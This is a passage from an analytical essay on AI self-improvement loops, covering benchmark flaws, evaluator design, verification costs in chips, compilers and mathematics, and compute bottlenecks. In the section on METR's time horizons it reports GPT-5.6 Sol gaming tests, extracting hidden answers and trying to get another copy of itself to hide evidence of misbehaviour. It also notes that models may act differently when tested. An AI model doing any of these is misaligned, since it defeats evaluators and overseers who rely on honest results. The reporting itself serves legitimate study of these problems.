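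None of these systems trained a new language model, which is the most important step in the AI self-improvement loop. The benchmark *CoEvoBench* (2026) includes this step. An AI system acting as the researcher gets a base model and a fixed amount of computing power, and can both train the model and rewrite the code around it. It sees only scores while it works, and the result is then tested on separate tasks. This setup guards against some shortcuts, but people still chose the tasks.

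### Two benchmarks that wore out

The SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that OpenAI published in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 candidates. A model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before somebody fixed it. Hidden tests then check whether the model's change fixes the problem and whether the rest of the code still works.

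The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of them. Many tests rejected correct solutions over details that the description never mentioned. One test, for example, accepted only solutions that contained a function named "get_annotation".

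If 59.4 percent of 138 tasks are flawed, that is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent, so a score of 80.9 percent left little room for improvement.

A model could still score higher by reproducing memorized answers. The tasks come from public projects, and every model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model correctly recalled which release of the software had introduced it. Memorization weakens the Darwin Gödel Machine's results less than one might expect, because the original and final agents used the same language model, with the same memorized answers, and the final agent's score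 of 50 percent is well below the ceiling.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro but withdrew this advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review with AI agents found 27.4 percent broken, and experienced engineers found 34.1 percent. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate may be higher partly because it also counts tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

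The best score on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Incomplete fixes, lucky guesses and copying could each explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A loop that selected models by either benchmark would have rewarded memorising and copying solutions as well as skill.

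### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

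| How METR counts attempts that involve cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

Counting cheating as failure may make the model look weaker than it is, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

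Better detection of cheating would help, but a detector is also an evaluator, and a model can learn to get past it and so get the same result as an honest model. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far less of this kind of behaviour, because they might have learned to conceal it.

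### Narrow and broad capabilities

A flawed measure doesn't necessarily stop a loop. To keep algorithms accelerating, AI systems need to improve only at the narrow capabilities that feed the loop, so a score that covers nothing else may be good enough. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the growth of broad capabilities accelerates as well only if

loop strength + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. The second term is the percentage change in pass-through for each 1 percent gain in efficiency. It is negative if better algorithms help less and less with broad work.

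Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loop strength is 1.1 and the change in pass-through is −0.3. The total is 0.8, so algorithmic progress accelerates while growth in broad capabilities slows. By the time algorithmic efficiency has risen 100-fold, it is growing about 60 percent faster than at the start, and broad capabilities are growing about 60 percent more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if larger models with better algorithms surpass people at optimising algorithms but lack the data to surpass them in other practical fields. They admit that the sharp division between narrow and broad is a simplification. A "narrow" acceleration could include most work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. Even so, a company whose benchmarks cover only the narrow work could see its research accelerate and wrongly conclude that its models were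 improving just as fast at everything.

### Evaluators that change

Developers can replace a measure that no longer works, as OpenAI did twice, and AI can help. OpenAI says better models now make it possible to find benchmark flaws that were once too costly or impractical to look for. Some systems also improve their own evaluators. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes research agents that strengthen the rubrics and checking programs used to judge their output.

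Lean, a programming language that can check every step of a formal proof, gives mathematics an unusually reliable evaluator. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check proofs from agents that rewrite how they search for them. When the best agent did well enough, the system retired problems that every agent had solved and added new ones, which were harder if the best agent had mastered the current level, but Lean itself stayed the same. On 244 separate problems, the best agent solved 45.1 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for the original agent and 32.0 percent for the best agent from a run with a fixed set of problems.

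The comparison is biased towards the changing benchmark, because Li and colleagues tested several agents from that run and only two from the other. Progress was also uneven. A ninth-generation agent solved only 11.9 percent of the separate problems, fewer than the original agent. Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that an agent that proves today's problems will be good at others. Developers also have to make sure that the agent proves the right statement. Li and colleagues blocked agents from substituting an unrelated theorem and from using Lean commands that allow gaps in a proof.

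Most research has no proof checker. The Red Queen Gödel Machine of Iacob and colleagues uses AI judges that improve alongside the agents. One judge grades all the work for a period without changing, while new judges compete on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. A new judge replaces the current one only if it does better on these cases, and the system then deletes all scores that depended on the old judge. If every judge's measured accuracy is within 2 percentage points of its true accuracy, a new judge can be at most 4 points less accurate than the one it replaces.

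Adding an AI code reviewer of this kind raised the agent's success rate on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, from 75.0 to 82.1 percent. These percentages would fit a test set of only 28 tasks, in which case the agent solved two more tasks with the reviewer. For paper writing, the share of papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers rose from 21.8 to 40.5 percent. This is weaker evidence because the panel may share the biases of the judges that guided the writer. Iacob and colleagues reduced one such bias by rewarding new judges for rejecting AI-written papers that an old judge had accepted. The new judges were equally strict with human and AI authors.

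Users and markets also judge AI systems, without anyone having to write a benchmark. If a coding agent merely games its tests, customers will notice that their software doesn't work. But customers may also prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. And they don't see most of the experiments behind a model, so they can't judge how well an AI system chose them.

All of these evaluators need something outside the system to show whether a change to them is an improvement. Li and colleagues use Lean for this, and Iacob and colleagues use past human decisions. Without an outside check, an agent and its judge could agree more and more while both got worse. But the check also limits what the judge can learn. A judge that always agreed with the human reviewers would also reproduce their mistakes. Iacob and colleagues recognise that a fixed set of known answers may limit the quality of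 the judges, which is one reason they added the test with AI-written papers.

The most relevant anchor for research ability is whether later models improve more for the same effort. Developers can observe this only after building those models, and by then a flawed evaluator may already have chosen the AI system that is working on the next model.

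## The cost of checking that an improvement is real

Even if AI developers had a measure of success that captured exactly what they wanted, they would still have to apply it to each proposed improvement, which can take longer than coming up with the improvement. Chips and compilers show how much work checking can take even when everyone agrees on what a correct result is.

### Testing and proving a chip design

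An adder, a circuit that adds two numbers, is one of the simplest parts of a processor. If each number has 64 bits (binary digits), there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all. Unlike an adder, most of a processor has memory, so its output also depends on what it did before, which multiplies the number of cases.

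Engineers therefore simulate the design on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They pick some that are likely to cause trouble, such as the largest possible numbers, and generate many others at random. They also measure coverage, which is how much of the design the tests have exercised. Because simulation leaves most inputs untested, it can't show that the design is free of errors.

A formal proof can cover all 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs to a 64-bit adder at once. The simplest kind of adder works like addition on paper, with 64 identical stages that each add two bits and the carry from the stage before. With three input bits, a stage has only eight cases to check. If it gets all eight right, a correct carry into one stage guarantees a correct carry into the next, so the whole adder is correct for every pair. Faster adders are less regular, but software can prove that they always agree with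 the simple one. Proofs about larger designs can need more time or memory than engineers have, so engineers usually save them for selected parts and properties.

Engineers call this checking verification. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey that Siemens EDA ran with the Wilson Research Group, reports that it takes roughly half of project time. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if customers think verification is hard. Of the 604 participants, 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and the rest on chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5 percent of the fixed-circuit group had a design that worked at first manufacture, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Most had to correct the design and pay for further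 manufacturing runs.

The 2024 figure was already the lowest in more than twenty years, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. But the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so the fall since then is better evidence than the comparison with earlier decades. Many participants also worked on processors and AI chips, which are especially complex. Foster warns against blaming any single cause. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) explains that a product can fail because of how its hardware, software and power control interact, even if every part of the chip is correct and every formal proof succeeds.

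Decades of faster computers have therefore not made checking a small part of chip design. Jed Harris, the former Intel engineer, said the extra computing power went into handling more complex chips, and the survey fits his account.

### Proved compilers and inherited flaws

Most compiler developers rely on tests, but Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote a computer-checkable proof for their C compiler, CompCert. The proof shows that if a C program has well-defined behaviour and CompCert translates it, the result behaves in a way that the C program allows. It doesn't guarantee that CompCert will accept every program or that the result will be fast, and it can't show that the C program does what its author wanted. CompCert produces assembly code, a readable form of machine code, and the proof doesn't cover the separate programs that turn this into machine code. The proof also assumes that the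 formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

In a 2009 article, Leroy reported that CompCert and its proof took about 42,000 lines and three person-years. The proof made up 76 percent of the lines and the compiler itself 14 percent. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in other C compilers by testing them with random programs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong translations in the parts that the proof covered. But anyone who adds a new optimisation to CompCert also has to extend the proof, so each improvement takes more work than it would in an ordinary compiler.

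When a compiler compiles itself, the new version does what its source code specifies only if the previous compiler translated that code faithfully. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, showed that a compiler's machine code can contain a flaw that its source code does not, and that the compiler can add this flaw to every new version of itself. Programmers can then read every line of the source code without finding anything wrong. His example was a deliberate back door that lets an intruder into other programs.

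The security researcher David A. Wheeler worked out how to check for this with an independent compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's machine code.

If the suspect compiler matches its source code, it should translate any program the same way as the compiler from step 1, just as Chiang's CompilerOne and CompilerTwo do. Step 2 should then give an exact copy of the suspect compiler. A match rules out a hidden flaw unless the independent compiler has the same one, but it doesn't show that the source code is correct. Wheeler used the method to check GCC, a widely used free compiler, with an Intel compiler as the independent one. The check takes little work because somebody else has already developed a second compiler.

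### How much slow checking holds back fast design

The computer architect Gene Amdahl is remembered for a formula that limits how much a partial speed-up can achieve. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose checking takes 60 percent of a project and doesn't get any faster. Then *p* is 0.4. If design becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.56 times as fast. Even instant design makes it only 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as fast. If checking becomes *v* times as fast as well, (1 − *p*)/*v* replaces 1 − *p* in the formula:

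| Design | Checking unchanged | Checking 2 times as fast | Checking 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.43 | 2.17 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.25 | 2 | 3.85 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.56 | 2.94 | 10 |
| Instant | 1.67 | 3.33 | 16.7 |

In this project, doubling the speed of checking helps more than doubling the speed of design. Once design is instant, only faster checking can speed up the project further. Human checking could therefore weaken the feedback loop in AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for such a bottleneck in their model.

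The formula assumes the amount of checking stays the same. When AI makes proposals easier to produce, people may produce more of them, and each one needs checking.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review and add to the main codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total was 3.1 times as high, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

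| Share of pull requests that received | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that received a person's written comments still rose by about two thirds. The number of reviewers grew almost as much, so each did roughly as much careful reviewing as before. Most of the extra pull requests either went to AI reviewers or received a person's approval without comment.

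The company doubled its engineers' output partly by changing how it checked their work. He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, since the share of changes that developers later undid stayed stable. But that measure would miss faults that appear only after months, or code that has become harder to maintain. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to acceptance, although they went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code.

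*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, followed code through to release. It used data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare developers who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers recorded 180 percent more sets of code changes but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. App stores gained new apps, but total app use did not rise.

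Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each later stage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI output can take the place of human effort, at 0.25. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, this corresponds to

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of work that reaches a stage and *H* is the human effort at that stage. If both start at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21 percent, and making it unlimited raises output by only 26 percent. Amdahl's formula would allow more, because it lets people spend the time they save on the slow part, whereas here *H* stays fixed.

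Checking is only part of this human work. People also decide what to build and whether a program is worth releasing, and GitHub data can't separate these decisions from review. Both studies cover ordinary software, so the exact figures may not apply to AI research. But they show that the amount of code written was already a poor guide to finished output at companies and in open projects that used the same kinds of tools as AI developers.

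### When a good checker already exists

Checking took much less work for a C compiler that AI agents wrote in early 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on it for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can compile Linux for three families of processors and pass 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. It compiles C but is written in Rust, so it can't compile itself.

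Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He writes that whatever checks the agents' work has to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. At first each agent could work alone on a different failing test. Linux was harder to divide up, and all 16 agents fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's changes.

He solved this with GCC. His test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. The agents could then fix different bugs at the same time. As in Wheeler's method, an independent compiler let him check a new one with little work.

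But people had spent decades writing GCC and the test suites, and the $20,000 covers none of that work. The tests also missed some of what matters in a compiler. Even with optimisations turned on, Claude's compiler produces slower programs than GCC with optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix its remaining limitations, but new features and fixes often broke something that had worked before. An AI system trying to discover something new has no finished version to compare its work with.

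### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Software can check those proofs very reliably, but the other results depend on human readers.

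The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected or clarified 14 others. One of the withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs nobody has checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

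Human checking is slow partly because the manuscripts are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A few hours of computing can therefore create weeks of work for an expert, and few people are experts on any one of these problems.

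Lean can reduce this work considerably. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These steps took 16 percent of the total time, far below verification's share in chip design.

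A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code describes a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and that OpenAI says the model may have found two proofs. Lean had checked every step of the Lean proof, but it can't check whether a paper in English makes the same argument.

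### AI as the checker

AI could make checking faster too. It often takes less skill to recognise a good solution than to find one, and an AI reviewer can work through thousands of changes without getting tired. If AI makes both checking and design ten times as fast, the whole project becomes ten times as fast, and the limit of 1.67 no longer applies. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants say they use AI or machine learning in chip verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent have integrated it broadly. Lack of trust in the results is one of the main obstacles.

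The reply is strongest when AI produces something that a simple, reliable program can check, such as a Lean proof. It is weaker when one AI model judges another's work, because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI author gets 10 percent of its changes wrong, and an AI reviewer misses one error in ten. If the two make their mistakes independently, 1 percent of all changes are wrong and get through. But suppose half of the author's errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares. The reviewer then misses all of those and a tenth of the rest:

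5% + 0.1 × 5% = 5.5%

Two more reviewers with the same misunderstanding would still let through just over 5 percent, whereas three independent reviewers would let through only 0.01 percent. The number of AI reviews is therefore a poor measure of how well a company has checked its code. The company could use models from different developers, but these may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. It could also have people check a random sample of what the AI reviewers approve, which would at least show how often those reviewers miss something that people can recognise.

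### Research findings and successor models

A research finding is harder to check than a translated program because it is a claim about cases that nobody has tried yet. A new training method may work well on small models and fail on large ones, as happened with the method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models. Results also vary by chance. Suppose scores from otherwise identical training runs have a standard deviation of one point. A developer then needs about 16 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of one point, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A gain of half a point takes about 63 runs of each. Halving the size of an improvement roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to confirm it, so checking gets harder as the large improvements run out.

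Safety is even harder to check, because developers have no complete specification of a safe model and can't list every situation it will encounter. To be 95 percent confident that serious failures happen less than once in a million uses, they need about three million trials without one. Even then, the result holds only if the trials resemble real use. A more capable successor will do work that earlier models couldn't, and it may behave differently if it detects a test.

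Developers also can't yet check a model by reading its parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Thompson's lesson applies loosely here, because an older model that writes training data for its successor or judges the successor's answers could pass on a flaw that doesn't appear anywhere in the training code. Wheeler's test has no direct equivalent, because a second training run with an independent model as teacher would produce a different successor, and developers couldn't tell from the differences which of the two was flawed.

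Slow checking holds back a self-improvement loop only if developers wait for the results. The company that He and colleagues studied kept up with its AI-written code by letting much of it skip human review, and an AI company in a race could do the same with research findings or safety tests. Its research would go faster at first, but undetected mistakes would build up in the code, data and findings behind later models. Tracing those mistakes could eventually use up the time saved.

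## Factories, chips and experiments as limits on speed

A new chip spends months in a factory, and a company in a hurry can't skip that step the way it can skip a code review. AI research doesn't face quite the same wait, because a better algorithm can run on chips the company already has. But experiments and training still need chips, and it is unclear how far extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of them.

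### From a finished layout to a working chip

Once engineers have finished a layout, a mask maker turns it into photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. The factory builds the circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. It adds a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, shines light through a mask and etches away the unwanted material, then repeats much the same process for the next layer. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, and no layer can start before the one below it is done. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that processing a wafer took about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and testing the chips added about six weeks.

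Faster design does not shorten these steps, or the slower work of developing new manufacturing processes and building factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started mass production with its 5-nanometre process in 2020, its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. In May 2020 it announced its first factory in Arizona, which began volume production in late 2024. In 2024 TSMC expected to spend more than $65 billion on three factories there, an average of over $20 billion each.

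| Step | Typical time | What faster design software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and checking a chip | One to three years | Shortens it |
| Making the wafers | 12 to 20 weeks | Nothing |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Nothing |
| Developing the next manufacturing process | Two to three years between generations | Helps with simulations, but not with physical experiments |
| Building a factory | About four and a half years in Arizona | Nothing |

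Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and 6 to manufacture and package, and engineers then find an error that takes another 6 to fix. The project lasts 36 months. If software cut the design work to a week, the project would last just over 12 months, so new chips could arrive about three times as often. Their transistors would be no smaller, because their size depends on the manufacturing process, and the factory could make no more chips than before.

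### AI in chip design

The best-known AI system for chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021. It places the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories, one at a time. It then receives a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding, and learns from earlier chips to place blocks better. The paper reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in less than six hours that were at least as good as those of human engineers. Google has used it for several generations of its TPUs, the chips on which it trains its AI models, so AI has helped to design the hardware behind later AI. AlphaEvolve, which sped up Gemini's training, also contributed at an earlier step of chip design by suggesting a simplification to the hardware description of a TPU arithmetic circuit.

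Other researchers disputed AlphaChip's advantage. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques and commercial software often did as well or better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, also criticised the original comparisons. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far too little computing power. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it worthwhile, but weaker evidence that it beats the best competing software, because outsiders can't rerun the comparison on Google's confidential designs.

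Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to cut chip design from years to days and use the resulting chips to train better AI. AlphaChip shortens placement, while Ricursive aims to shorten the whole design stage, including the checking that takes up about half of it. If the company succeeds, a customer could get a chip tailored to a particular AI model much sooner, but the factory would still take several months to make it.

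### Better algorithms on existing chips

A better chip design is of no use until a factory has made the chip, whereas a company can copy a better algorithm to every computer it owns within hours. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. To get the same result from hardware, it would have to double its number of chips. This is the main reason to doubt that the slow pace of the chip loop carries over to AI.

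But programmers could always rebuild a compiler without a factory too, and compiling it with itself still produced only a single gain, because its source code determined what it did. Not needing a factory removes a delay, but it doesn't make each improvement lead to a bigger one.

AI also needs far more hardware than a compiler does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the chips that run AI researchers. In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that each chip delivers on those tasks. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, while if only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do slow down the rest. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed staff and number of chips, both must improve fast enough, which in the model means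 that each has a return above one.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in 49 percent of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies spend heavily on chips for experiments and training, but the simulations leave out any shortage of these chips, which would lower the 49 percent figure.

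Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, basic research and the generation of training data. The split is approximate because it relies on press reports of OpenAI's total spending and Epoch's own estimates of each model's training cost. But the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

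These figures show that companies find experiments worth paying for, but not that research would stop without them. When a researcher's time costs more than the computing power, it makes sense to try ten ideas without thinking hard about which is best. If AI researchers were abundant and chips scarce, a company would plan its experiments more carefully.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

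The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Demirer and colleagues put it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort in software. For experimental compute and researchers, it is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and the company's target research output stays the same. If the elasticity is below one, a shortage of either input limits research output, and a company that keeps adding researchers but no compute eventually gains almost nothing.

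Let *L* be the amount of research labour, human or AI, let *E* be experimental compute, and let both start at 1 with equal weight. In the standard formula, the pace of progress is then

- 2 / (1/*E* + 1/*L*) if the elasticity is 0.5,
- √(*E* × *L*) if it is 1,
- (½√*E* + ½√*L*)² if it is 2.

With compute fixed at 1, adding researchers has these effects:

| Researchers | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
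|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and other inputs is 0.5, unlimited researchers can at most double the pace. The formula is then the same as Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up and the other half unchanged. If the elasticity is 1, a hundredfold increase in researchers gives a tenfold increase in pace.

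The elasticity also determines how the feedback loop changes as AI researchers multiply. At 0.5, the first doubling of research labour raises the pace by 33 percent, but going from 100 to 200 times the starting labour raises it by only 0.5 percent. AI's contribution to the loop strength therefore fades, leaving only the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. At 1, fixed compute halves AI's contribution, however many AI researchers there are. Above 1, the reduction disappears as AI researchers become abundant.

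### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of each company's headcount, wages and computing power, and of the price of renting chips. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over these years. If companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, that would suggest the two are good substitutes.

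They do find this with their first model, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results differ because the largest training runs grew so quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher, and the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger.

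| | Computing power | Experiments the size of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | A tenth | 100 times as high |
| Amount per researcher | 100 times as much | A tenth as many |
| Elasticity of substitution | 2 | 0.5 |

The same purchases look like easy substitution under one model and a bottleneck under the other. The choice between them depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, which price data can't show.

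The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much for research as for training that year, although it counts only the final runs of released models as training. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity if the true ratio were constant, but could distort it badly if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also fixes the number of full-size experiments each company could run, so the second estimate reflects only changes in headcount, which are a weak basis for a claim about experiments.

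The first model also has problems. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its result, but it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of one. With equal weights, this still allows unlimited researchers to speed up progress about 325-fold, so a value slightly below one may matter little in practice. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

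### What fixed compute does to the return to research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, approach the problem through the return to research, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. For OpenAI after November 2022, they estimate continuous growth rates of 1.3 a year for computing power and 0.85 for staff. They give compute about two thirds of the weight because it takes up about two thirds of research spending. Algorithmic efficiency grew at 1.1, which means it roughly tripled every year. The return is therefore

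1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This return is close to one, but it assumes that computing power grows along with research labour. If compute stays fixed and the elasticity of substitution between the two is one, only labour's one-third share of the effect remains, and the return falls to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill also estimated the return using counts of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were above one, but all fall below one after the same correction.

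Ho and Whitfill don't treat this as proof that progress will slow. They point out that counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a computer vision technique used in language models, and that counting one company's staff misses academic research. They also doubt the underlying model, which economists built for inputs that grow by a few percent a year. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though their experiments would take longer to run.

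Their remedy is to experiment on AI research itself. A company could randomly give its researchers different computing budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. The second test is most expensive at the largest scale, where the answer matters most, because it requires a training run of that size.

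### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

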